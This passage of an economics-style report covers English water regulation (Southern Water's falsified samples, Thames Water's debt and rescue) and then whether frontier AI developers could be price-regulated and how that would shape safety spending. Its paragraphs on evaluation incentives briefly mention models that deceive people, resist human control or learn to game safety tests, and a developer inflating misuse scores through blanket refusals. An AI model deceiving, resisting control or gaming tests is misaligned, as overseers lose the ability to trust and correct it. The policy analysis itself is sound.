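The average in the last column is the best guide, because the totals for earlier years leave out overflows without monitors. The average did not clearly improve between 2020 and 2024, and its fall in 2022 came in a dry year. Nobody knows whether spills are more or less common now than in 1989.

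The counting rule also affects the totals. Any discharge within the first 12 hours counts as one spill, and each further 24-hour period with a discharge adds another, so a single discharge lasting three days counts as four. The monitors record when an overflow is running but not how much comes out, so small and large discharges of the same length produce the same record.

### Southern Water's false samples

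Monitoring a company does not help if it can tamper with what is measured. Since about 2010, water companies have taken many of the samples that show whether their treatment works comply with the law. When Southern Water's staff expected a sample to fail, they stopped treated sewage from leaving the works, sometimes by taking it away in tankers. This left nothing to sample, so the works did not record a failure.

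Ofwat found that Southern Water had misreported its performance between 2010 and 2017, and in 2019 it imposed a package worth £126m. Only £3m was a formal fine, and the rest went back to customers. About £32m of the package replaced penalties that Southern had avoided by misreporting. Linking money to reported performance had therefore made misreporting more profitable.

In July 2021, a court fined Southern another £90m for the pollution itself. The company had pleaded guilty to 51 offences, covering nearly 7,000 illegal discharges between 2010 and 2015 off the coasts of Kent, Sussex and Hampshire. Although Southern was in financial trouble, Macquarie took control of it two months later and put in more than £1bn.

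### Thames Water's penalties

In May 2025, Ofwat fined Thames £122.7m, its largest penalty to that date. Of this, £104.5m was for failing to operate and upgrade its sewage works properly, and £18.2m was for paying dividends that its performance did not justify. A company that already struggles to pay its debts may not be able to pay a fine without cutting useful spending.

MPs call this a "doom loop". The Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Reject Thames Water investors* (2026) forecasts that Thames will incur more than £900m in penalties over the next five years, or about £180m a year that it could otherwise spend on improvements. The Commission suggested that a failing company might need some relief from fines while it recovers. The MPs disagreed because they thought the public would see such relief as a reward for failure.

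Deciding whether to waive penalties is easier if the company changes owners. Thames Water's old shareholders have already lost their investment, so a fine now would take money from its lenders or from repairs. Relief for new owners would not reward the people who ran the company badly. But if lenders expect the regulator to waive penalties whenever a company owes too much, they have less reason to refuse further loans.

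### Four causes of poor service

Helm, in *Water after the Cunliffe Commission*, describes how everyone involved has someone to blame: politicians for pressing regulators to keep prices down, the Environment Agency for poor policing, Ofwat for allowing financial engineering, and the companies for mismanagement and large payouts. These are different problems, and more money from customers would solve only one of them:

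| Cause | What happens | Would a larger allowance help? |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance too low | The company spends all its money and still cannot keep up | Yes |
| Allowance not spent | The company postpones work and keeps part of the money | No, unless it must return money for unfinished work |
| Weak environmental enforcement | The company breaks its permit because it expects to get away with it | No |
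| Too much debt | Interest uses up cash, and owners have little left to lose | Only for a time |

The evidence that Ofwat set allowances too low is mixed. Its reviews cut average bills by about 5% from 2015 and 12% from 2020, before inflation, while pipes were ageing. But much of the cut reflected cheaper borrowing, which should not have reduced the money for repairs. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate what they need. Thames asked for £24.5bn for 2025 to 2030, but Ofwat allowed £20.5bn and rated its plan inadequate.

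Companies can profit from unspent allowances, a familiar weakness of price caps. Addleshaw Goddard's *What is the Cunliffe Report?*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's findings, explains that underspending on maintenance counts as an efficiency saving, which companies can use for other costs or pay out as dividends. The Commission proposed new mechanisms to ensure that companies spend enough on maintenance. These would need an independent measure of the pipes' condition, since a company could otherwise spend the full amount on the wrong pipes.

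Southern is the clearest case of weak enforcement. It broke the law for years at works it was already supposed to be running properly, and regulators judged it on evidence it supplied itself. The Environment Agency's government grant for environmental protection fell by more than half during the 2010s, which reduced the chance that an inspector would notice the breaches.

Debt explains Thames's crisis better than it explains pollution across the industry. The Liberal Democrats' *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill* lists the Environment Agency's ratings for 2025, in which the nine large English companies earned 16 of a possible 36 stars, the lowest total since the ratings began in 2011. Thames and Southern got one star each. Three of the other companies belong to groups listed on the stock exchange, all with lower gearing than Thames, but their ratings range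 from four stars for Severn Trent to two for United Utilities and one for South West Water. Moderate debt does not guarantee good environmental performance, and Severn Trent's result is hard to reconcile with the view that private owners always neglect rivers.

### Scotland and Wales

Scottish Water belongs to the public, borrows from the Scottish government and pays no dividends. Welsh Water has had no shareholders since 2001, when a not-for-profit company called Glas Cymru bought it entirely with borrowed money. It has since reduced its gearing from more than 90% to about 60% by keeping its surpluses. The Commission's figures make both look better than England:

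| | England | Wales | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bodies with good status | 16.1% | 29.9% | 66% |
| Water bodies with poor status | 19.9% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| People per square kilometre | 438 | 151 | 70 |
| Land used for farming | 67% | 90% | 69% |

Ownership is only one of the differences between England and Scotland. England has six times as many people per square kilometre, so it produces more sewage for its area. The figures also come from different years, and Scotland's include groundwater. Comparing sewage spills would test the companies more directly, but Scottish Water was monitoring only a small share of its overflows when nearly all of England's already had monitors.

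Welsh Water, which has no shareholders, is the better test of whether shareholders are the problem, because Ofwat regulates it in much the same way as the English companies. In 2023 it admitted that dozens of its treatment works had been breaking their permits, some of them for years. In 2024 it agreed to pay about £40m for misreporting leakage and water use. So managers can hide poor results even without shareholders who gain from it. Its structure does prevent owners from taking cash out, but that is a narrower benefit than its supporters sometimes claim.

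### The 2024 price review

In December 2024, Ofwat allowed water companies in England and Wales to spend £104bn between 2025 and 2030, much more than in the previous five years. Average bills would rise by 36% before inflation. The allowed return was about 4% after inflation.

Anglian, Northumbrian, Southern, Wessex and South East appealed against Ofwat's decision, seeking another £2.7bn from customers. In October 2025, the CMA provisionally allowed £556m, mostly because borrowing had become more expensive since the decision. Thames put off its own appeal while it negotiated with its lenders.

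Ofwat also tightened its financial rules. Since 2023, companies' licences have required them to consider service to customers and the environment when paying dividends. Since April 2025, companies with weak credit ratings have needed Ofwat's permission to pay dividends. Both rules take effect after the debt has built up. According to Frontier Economics' *Setting a minimum capital requirement for the water sector* (2025), Ofwat considered stopping dividends once gearing passed a set level during the 2024 review, and regarded gearing above 70% as unsustainable in the long run.

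### Replacing Ofwat

The Independent Water Commission's *Interim Report* (2025) argued that water companies should be low-risk, low-return businesses, which would attract patient investors. The Commission, under Sir Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, published its conclusions in July 2025. Its terms of reference were to improve the privatised system, so it did not compare that system with public ownership.

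Its final report proposed merging Ofwat with the drinking-water inspectorate and the water functions of the two environmental regulators. Supervisors would follow each company closely instead of relying mainly on cost comparisons. The new regulator would be able to block changes of ownership and set minimum levels of capital, much as bank regulators do.

A minimum capital rule would limit the problem in the debt example. If owners always had to fund at least 35% of the rate base with their own money, they would have at least £350m at stake in the £1,000m company. Financing would cost more, because shareholders expect a higher return than lenders. But bills would not necessarily rise, since customers already pay a return based on 55% debt.

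A single regulator would also have to deal with the consequences of its own decisions, whereas until now Ofwat could hold down a company's spending while another body dealt with the pollution. MPs on the environment committee tentatively support the merger, but they worry that a powerful regulator could grow too close to the companies it supervises.

In a January 2026 white paper, the government accepted many of the proposals, but by 2 December it had not published the Water Bill it had promised for that year. Ofwat remains in charge until Parliament passes one. The bill is also due to remove limits, all below 3%, on the government's shareholdings in the major companies, according to Business Quarter's *Water Bill widens state ownership options* (2026). Hardy (2026), in *Regional water councils*, told Parliament that ministers have asked local leaders to set up eight regional water councils,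 one for each river basin district, to identify priorities. An Act of 2025 had already given Ofwat power to ban bonuses at failing companies.

### Thames Water in late 2026

If a water company fails, the government or Ofwat can ask the High Court to put it into special administration. An administrator keeps the water running while the company finds new owners and restructures its debts. In principle, a company can also enter special administration for poor performance, but MPs found the legal tests so vague that only insolvency is a credible trigger. This makes the threat useless against a company that performs badly but can still borrow.

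Thames Water has been borrowing to stay out of special administration. In February 2025, the High Court approved an emergency loan of up to £3bn at 9.75% interest. An earlier minister rejected one rescue offer from Thames's lenders (Conchie and Alencar, 2026, *Reynolds never met Thames Water investors before rejecting deal*). In July 2026, Andy Burnham was reportedly set to choose administration, which could cost taxpayers £2bn (Armstrong, 2026, *Burnham risks £2bn bill in Thames Water special administration*). By November, when Burnham was prime minister, the government had reportedly shelved the idea (Mortimer, 2026, *Zack Polanski Attacks Labour’s Water Industry Links*).

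On 1 December, Thames's board recommended a new offer from London & Valley Water, a group of its senior lenders. Wraight (2026), in *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat*, gives the terms:

- Lenders would write off about £7.4bn, including 40% of the main class of debt.
- The group would put in £3.5bn as shareholders and lend up to £6.55bn more.
- Gearing would start at 52% and rise to about 59% by 2030.
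- Thames would pay all its outstanding Ofwat fines without recovering the money from customers.
- It would pay no dividends until it leaves Ofwat's turnaround regime, which it does not expect before April 2035, unless it returns to the stock market first.

The government would also get a "golden share", which Reuters' *Thames Water’s creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026) describes as a way to enforce the new owners' promises.

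The offer would undo much of the borrowing since privatisation and give owners a substantial sum to lose. Lenders would also take a large loss, which should make other lenders more careful. But the group wants Ofwat to adjust the 2024 price decision, and its planned spending of £21.1bn is still £3.4bn less than Thames originally said it needed. The stock market exception could also let dividends resume years before 2035. In September, the environment committee had urged ministers to reject the lenders' earlier proposals, arguing that the lenders wanted quick profits and that the public knew too little about the more than 100 firms in the group. Administration could also cut the debt and would let the government look for other owners, but taxpayers would have to fund the company in the meantime.

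Thames's results for the six months to September show how little time it has. Business Quarter's *Thames Water debt rises as profits fall* (2026) reports net debt of £19.81bn, up £1.29bn since March. Investment rose by 21% to £1.52bn, and pollution incidents fell by 18%. But in a hot, dry summer, the average interruption to customers' supply lasted 17 minutes, up from just under four minutes a year earlier. Including investment and interest, the company spent £827m more than it received. It had £722m of cash and available credit left, some of which it could use only with its lenders' consent.

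Thames Water's lenders have approved another £2.4bn of emergency borrowing but have committed only £600m of it. They have also agreed to postpone 2027 repayments until March 2028, and the court will consider that plan on 13 January 2027, according to *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors holding over £12bn* (Wraight, 2026). Ofwat has not yet decided whether to accept the rescue.

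## Whether frontier AI could be put under a price control

Ofwat sets Thames Water's prices because the company's customers have no other pipes to use. By contrast, as of December 2026, several frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, compete with one another, and no authority sets what they charge. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead, with Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also building frontier models. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its findings, models from two rival developers topped the research group's capability index in November.

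Some legal scholars nevertheless expect the industry to drift towards monopoly, and want utility-style rules in place before it does.

### The argument for natural monopoly

A natural monopoly exists when one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two can. If C is the cost of producing an output Q, which two companies could split into Q₁ and Q₂, the condition is:

**C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)**

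Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning meets the definition of a natural monopoly. Training a model costs a great deal, but answering one more question costs very little, so the average cost per answer falls as use grows. Users also supply data that can improve the model, which attracts more users.

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) extends the argument to the whole supply chain. A few firms dominate advanced chipmaking, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, which rents out the machines that models run on. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the industry's structure is fairly stable and that delay gives companies time to entrench their power, so they reject the common view that AI changes too fast to regulate.

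Narechania and Sitaraman make a prominent case for treating AI like a utility, drawing their remedies from railway and telephone law. A 1906 American statute barred railways from carrying most goods produced by companies they partly owned, and a similar rule could stop cloud companies from favouring their own AI models. Other rules could require chip makers, cloud companies and model developers to serve all customers on equal terms, and cloud companies to publish their prices. Narechania and Sitaraman mention that regulators have sometimes set utilities' prices directly, but their proposals for AI concentrate on separation and equal access and don't include a worked-out price cap.

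### The argument against

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the cost of training matters only in proportion to the size of the market. They describe a market in which a $1bn training run and $5bn of running costs bring in more than $10bn of revenue. The table compares that with a hypothetical network whose costs are mostly fixed:

| | One company's cost | Two companies' total cost | Increase |
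|---|---|---|---|
| Network: $5bn fixed, $1bn to run | $6bn | $11bn | 83% |
| AI: $1bn to train, $5bn to run | $6bn | $7bn | 17% |

Both rows meet the formal condition for natural monopoly, but the waste from having a second AI company is small enough for competition to be worth it. The comparison somewhat understates that waste because it counts only one training run, while each rival also pays for its own experiments, failed runs and next model.

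A company willing to stay slightly behind the frontier can spend far less. OpenAI spent more than $100m training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, while DeepSeek reported spending just over $5m to train a better one in late 2024, excluding the research that made the lower cost possible. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match a $1bn model two years later for $125m. They argue that railways would have been much weaker monopolies if the cost of laying track had fallen that quickly in the 19th century.

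They also doubt that users' data gives the leader a lasting advantage. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Good problems matter more for this than having many users. Customers also have different tastes, and some pay for two models at once.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the most direct check on prices. In late 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Narechania and Sitaraman had doubted that open models would provide much competition, because the companies that own the cloud can favour their own products. They point out that Firefox lost out to the browsers of large companies that had copied its features. Tabarrok (2026), in *The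 Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, adds that frontier developers are also cutting their own costs quickly, which makes open models a smaller threat than they appear.

Events since 2024 support Goldstein and Salib's view of the market for AI models more than Narechania and Sitaraman's. Narechania and Sitaraman wrote before DeepSeek released its low-cost model and before developers turned to reinforcement learning. Their case is stronger for chips and cloud computing, which even Goldstein and Salib consider more concentrated than models. The market for models could still change if a leading developer used its unreleased models to advance its research faster than others could copy the results.

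### A product that keeps changing

If one developer did pull well ahead of its rivals, a regulator would first have to define the product it was pricing. A kilowatt-hour is the same product from year to year, but AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text, and a token from a better model is worth more.

Whether the price of AI rises or falls can depend on the unit chosen. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the newest frontier models rises 3- to 18-fold, because they are bigger or do more work on each question. A price cap would therefore have to fall steeply if it were set for a fixed level of performance, but rise if it were set for running the newest models.

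A cap per token would also risk the quality problem that Spence described. Many models give better answers with more computing time. A capped developer could quietly reduce that time, and few customers could prove it. A cap tied to test scores would encourage the developer to train its models for the tests.

The regulator could avoid some of this by capping the price of one named, unchanging model, which is the easiest product to define. But rivals can soon match an old model, so it needs a price cap less than newer models do.

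### Costs and the rate base

Price reviews start from a company's recent costs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433m on computing in 2023 and nearly $10bn in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 90 times the 2023 rate. A five-year allowance based on 2023 costs would have been far too low well before it expired.

A cost-of-service regulator could follow spending more closely, but it would have to judge which spending was reasonable. Goldstein and Salib expect most of the industry's large research bets to fail and a few to be revolutionary. If customers pay for every failed training run, the developer has little reason to choose its bets carefully. But the developer may stop taking risks if the regulator won't let it charge customers for failures, as American regulators did with some nuclear plants.

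The rate base raises a similar difficulty. Data centres and chips have purchase prices, though developers rent many of them. The trained model is harder to value. If it cost $1bn and the regulator spread that evenly over five years, it would still be worth $600m in the rate base after two years, but on the eight-month halving estimate a rival could train its equal for $125m. Customers would owe $248m for the third year alone ($200m of depreciation plus an 8% return on the $600m), about twice what it would cost to replace the model. They would pay that only if they had no other supplier. The regulator could write the model off faster, but it would then need to forecast how quickly models lose value.

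### What X would have to be

Under a price cap, the regulator has to predict how fast the company's costs can fall. The best evidence for AI comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI. The researchers found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests in mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Answering a set of PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

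If inflation is 3%, a 13-fold yearly fall implies an X of about 95. British Telecom's first X was 3. The next table applies several of Epoch AI's rates to a service that costs $1m today:

| Yearly fall in cost | Where Epoch AI finds it | X, with 3% inflation | Cost after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7-fold | A level of performance two years old | 82 | $436 |
| 7-fold | Games, slowest estimate | 89 | $59 |
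| 13-fold | Average | 95 | $2.69 |
| 19-fold | Mathematics, fastest estimate | 98 | $0.40 |

If the regulator sets X at 95 and costs fall 7-fold a year instead of 13-fold, by the fifth year the company may charge only $2.69 for something that costs it $59, and it will have gone bankrupt long before then. If costs fall 19-fold a year, it may charge nearly seven times its cost. A six-point error in X, such as 95 instead of 89, changes the fifth-year price by a factor of 22. If British Telecom's X had been wrong by one point, its price after five years would have been off by about 5%.

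No single X would fit, because costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye report a 75-fold yearly decline at first, slowing to 4.7-fold after two years. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competition removes it, so some of the decline may be in profit margins rather than costs. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. The figures also follow the cheapest model from any developer, and a monopolist might improve more slowly. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

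Frequent reviews would reduce the error but weaken the incentive to cut costs. They would have to be very frequent, because the cost of a given AI result falls about 13-fold in a year. Ofgem took more than a year to decide one application about short pieces of iron gas pipe. The regulator could instead tie the cap to rivals' prices, but if there are rivals, competition is probably already holding prices down.

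### Captive customers and a regulator with power

Most customers of AI developers can switch to another supplier. A business that has built its work around one company's models may find switching expensive, and Narechania and Sitaraman treat this kind of lock-in as a real harm. Such a business is still less tied to its supplier than a household is to its water company.

A government could make customers captive by restricting the alternatives, including open-weight models. Doing so would be legally difficult in the United States. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

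A price regulator would also need a clear legal basis from Congress so that investors could rely on the regulator's promises. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, describes the government's present control over AI as an approach that rests instead on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

### What the American government can already do

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme for the most capable models. A developer can give the government up to 30 days to assess a new model before sharing it with trusted partners, according to the law firm Fenwick's guide, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The government uses a classified process to decide which models the scheme covers. The order states that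 it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and another model, Fable, from public access. The models returned on 1 July. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It received approval for a general release in July.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. By October the administration still had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, but the criticism comes from more than one political camp. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had described the scheme as involuntary pre-approval.

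These powers do not cover prices, but they could affect competition. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. If that happened repeatedly, the government might help create the kind of monopoly that price controls are meant to restrain.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

A more settled form of control would resemble bank supervision. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes rules for any company that spends more than, say, $1bn a year on AI research and development. The rules could cover the models the company sells, as well as how it guards its technical secrets, vets its staff and uses models internally.

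They prefer a threshold based on a company's spending to one based on the computing power used in training, such as the one in a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. That month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Companies change more slowly than models, so a spending threshold should need fewer revisions. It could still miss a company like DeepSeek if copying frontier models stays cheap.

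This is the closest existing proposal to how Ofgem or Ofwat regulates, because utility regulators also supervise companies rather than single products. But neither the proposal nor the government's current powers would set a price. Both cover only safety, which is HSE's role for Britain's gas mains, while Ofgem decides what customers pay.

Keeping safety regulation separate from price control has a large advantage for AI. A safety regulator can require a test or delay a release without forecasting the X factor in a price cap, valuing a model or choosing a monopolist. Developers can keep competing, and no official has to weigh safety measures against lower prices.

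Without a price control, nobody guarantees the money for safety work. Ofgem can include a safety programme in a company's allowance and take the money back if the company doesn't do the work. An AI developer has to pay for required work out of its own revenue, and it may struggle to raise its prices if its rivals don't have the same duty. A safety regulator also may not know how much a developer spends on safety. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal could help, because a threshold based on research spending already requires someone to examine the company's accounts.

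## How each form of control would change an AI developer's safety spending

Predictions about how price control would affect an AI developer's safety spending are inferences from other industries. Suppose one developer dominated the market, its customers had no alternative, and a regulator decided what it could charge. The record of electricity, gas, telephone and water companies gives some idea of which safety work the developer would do willingly and which it would put off.

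### What developers spend now

Nobody seems to have compiled comparable totals of what AI developers spend on safety. The nearest figures come from Anthropic, which filed to list its shares in October 2026. A Chinese business site's summary of the filing, Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), gives revenue of $16.3bn for the first half of the year and the company's first quarterly operating profit, $974m in the second quarter. Computing and infrastructure took 48% of the revenue, or about $7.8bn, but that figure doesn't separate safety tests from training models or answering customers' questions.

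According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1bn over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI independently. Anthropic's $1bn would average $200m a year, about 1.3% of its yearly computing bill at the rate of early 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, raised about $71m in commitments in six months, less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing in half a year. Neither figure includes Anthropic's own safety staff, so they don't show its total safety effort.

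Safety indexes grade companies' practices, not their spending. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities, protection for whistleblowers and safety research. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ on "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. The grades are based largely on public material, and four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A low grade may therefore partly reflect a company's secrecy.

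The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approach a danger limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A developer that pauses loses sales and its lead over rivals. Safety budgets don't include these losses, so any spending total may leave out the most expensive safety measure.

### Safety, compliance and product quality

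Safety work reduces the chance that a model causes serious harm, whether through misuse or its own behaviour. Compliance means meeting a rule and being able to prove it. A company can comply with a rule requiring a safety test by running a weak one. Product quality is what customers notice, such as correct answers and quick responses.

Safety and service quality overlap, since customers don't want a model that deletes their files. But when a model refuses to help design a weapon, most of the benefit goes to people who are not customers. The price-capped monopoly in Spence's analysis ignored much of what its customers would pay for better service. An AI developer could take full account of its customers' wishes and still spend too little on safety, because other people would bear much of the harm.

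Managers may care about those strangers anyway. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors. This structure might protect safety work that earns nothing. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Welsh Water is also a reason for caution, because it misreported its performance even though it had no shareholders.

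### $1bn for computers or researchers

Suppose the dominant developer is considering spending an extra $1bn on safety, a little more than Anthropic's operating profit for the second quarter of 2026. It can buy computers that will test models for five years or pay safety researchers for one year. The regulator allows a 10% return on capital, and capital costs the company 8%.

Under rate-of-return regulation, the computers enter the rate base. They earn $100m in the first year and cost $80m to finance, which leaves shareholders $20m. The extra profit shrinks as the computers lose value, and over five years it is worth about $50m in today's money. Customers also repay the researchers' salaries, but without any added profit. The developer therefore has a reason to buy computers even if researchers would find more dangers, but it is a fairly weak one because $50m is only 5% of the outlay. Managers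 who expected the researchers to prevent one costly scandal would probably still hire them.

Under a price cap, the developer pays for either option out of profit until the next review. If the review is five years away, shareholders lose about $1bn either way, and the developer will do the work only if it prevents losses of its own. If the review is two years away, the regulator may add the computers' remaining value of $600m to the rate base at that point. Customers would then pay that amount, leaving the developer with a little under half the cost. The developer could not recover salaries it had already paid in this way, so a bias towards equipment can reappear under a price cap as the review approaches.

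With automatic pass-through, customers pay for either option and nothing restrains waste. The developer could hire 1,000 researchers where 500 would do. It could also relabel ordinary work as safety work, which is easier in AI than in most regulated industries because the same computers can test one model and train the next, and research that makes models follow instructions improves both safety and the product. If a developer with a $15bn computing budget moved 5% of it into the safety account, customers would pay an extra $750m for no extra safety.

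The table gives the gain or loss to shareholders in today's money, assuming that the regulator approves all the spending. In the first row it also resets prices at once:

| Form of control | Computers | Salaries | Likely behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of return | +$50m | $0 | Buys computers, perhaps too many |
| Price cap, review in five years | −$1bn | −$1bn | Does only the work that protects its own income |
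| Price cap, review in two years | About −$0.5bn | −$1bn | Prefers computers, or waits for the review |
| Totex, with half of any overspend shared | About −$0.5bn | About −$0.5bn | Chooses on merit, but spends too little |
| Pass-through without profit | $0 | $0 | Spends freely and relabels other work |
| "Use it or lose it" allowance of $1bn | $0 | $0 | Spends the full amount, whether or not it helps |

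The developer's third option would be to postpone a release. Suppose a two-month delay costs it $1bn in profit from lost sales. Under a price cap, the developer would bear the whole loss. Pass-through normally covers money a company spends, not sales it gives up, although Alberta's regulator once accepted a claim that included lost revenue. A regulator that reimbursed tests but not delays would encourage a developer to test heavily and then release the model on schedule whatever the tests found.

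### Which measures could carry a payment

A price cap gives the developer little reason to protect outsiders, so the regulator might add a quality incentive. Britain initially put 2% of revenue at stake in its incentive for power cuts. At that rate, a developer with yearly revenue of $33bn, twice Anthropic's figure for the first half of 2026, could gain or lose roughly $650m. That would pay for a lot of safety work, but it would also give the developer a reason to manipulate the measurements used to set the reward or penalty.

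**Reported incidents** are the obvious starting point. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The 55% rise could mean that AI became more dangerous, that more people used it or that more people reported problems. Counting incidents per user and weighting them by severity would help. A harder problem is that the developer often learns of an incident first, so rewarding a low count gives it a reason to hide incidents. Suppose each reported incident costs the company $5m and outsiders discover one in five of those it hides. Hiding incidents is then profitable unless the penalty for concealment is above $25m. Southern Water's false samples show what a company can do when concealment is profitable. The regulator would do better to tie no money to the count and punish concealment heavily.

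**Resistance to misuse** is more promising. Outside testers can try to get prohibited help from a model and record how often they succeed or how many hours it takes. The regulator can keep the attacks secret and change them often. A developer could still improve its score by making the model refuse every question about chemistry, so the test must also include harmless questions and penalize refusals to answer them. Even a model with a perfect score could be misused if it were stolen, because the thief could remove the safeguards.

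**Evaluation results** are the worst thing to pay a developer for. Some evaluations look for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon. If a developer earned money when its tests found nothing, it would have a reason to test half-heartedly. Other evaluations examine whether a model deceives people or resists control. AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is already hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game these tests. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Paying for good scores would make the results even harder to interpret.

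The **time to fix a fault** is easy to verify once an outsider has reported it. But the developer may block only the exact wording in the report without fixing the underlying weakness. An AI regulator could keep a fault open until testers try variations on it a month later and none work, just as Ofgem waits before it treats a power cut as over. The penalty should grow with the delay, unlike California's flat fine for slow telephone repairs.

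A cautious regulator would pay modest sums for misuse resistance and repair times, and use the other two measures to decide where to investigate. But none of the four would reliably capture model theft or harm from a model used only inside the company, and they would give no warning of a first catastrophe that no smaller accident preceded. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise during internal use, often long before release.

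### What a yardstick could do with four developers

Yardstick competition might help if the dominant developer still had a few smaller rivals, but it would be a bad way to set safety budgets. Suppose four developers each spend $1bn on safety, and each receives an allowance equal to the average of what the other three spend. If one cuts its spending to $400m, it still receives $1bn and keeps $600m. The allowances of the other three fall to $800m, so each loses $200m unless it cuts too. Neglect would look like efficiency, as it did at the electricity company that dismissed its repair crews.

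Comparing results would be more useful. If three developers repair a type of fault within two weeks and the fourth takes two months, the regulator has good reason to ask why. Running the same secret attacks against every model would also show whether a weakness is common to all of them or specific to one company's.

Test scores are harder to compare, as METR found when it estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before. Using Anthropic's index, it put the pace at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the second is right, a yardstick based on benchmarks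 would reward companies for tuning their models to score well on them.

A yardstick also can't show whether the best company is safe enough. The Future of Life Institute's index is already a yardstick with no money attached, rather like Ontario's scorecards for electricity distributors. On existential safety, a developer could tie for best in the industry with a D+. The weakened promises to pause have the same problem, because a company that will pause only if its rivals do has let them set its standard.

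### When the harm exceeds what the company can pay

Financial penalties deter a company less when the damage it could cause exceeds the company's value, as it did for PG&E. Anthropic is much richer than PG&E was, with about $131bn on hand in October 2026 by Mowshowitz's account, but losses could run into trillions if a model helped someone start a pandemic. For harm that large, the regulator needs tools that apply before the harm occurs.

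A regulator could require specific work, as Britain does for iron gas mains. An AI regulator could write similar rules for storing models securely and recording how staff use them. It could not yet write a reliable list of tests for loss of control, since nobody has established which tests work.

Compulsory insurance would give insurers a financial stake in AI developers' safety. They could insist on precautions and charge careless companies more. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there has been no AI catastrophe. Cover would also fall far short of the losses in the worst case. American nuclear plants partly address this shortfall by sharing losses. Each site carries about $500m of private insurance, and the owners of all the reactors share losses above that, up to a limit, which gives each owner a reason to worry about the others' safety. With only three or four AI developers,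 the same rule would leave each with a large share of the losses, though they might respond by lobbying together for a lower limit.

A regulator can use licence conditions to penalise a company without a lawsuit or a disaster. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8bn for the third quarter of 2026, so suspending all its sales for a week would cost it about $1.3bn. But a suspension would also hurt a dominant developer's customers, so threatening one would be little more credible than threatening to shut down PG&E. A threat to hold back the developer's next model is more credible, because customers can keep using the current one.

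### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

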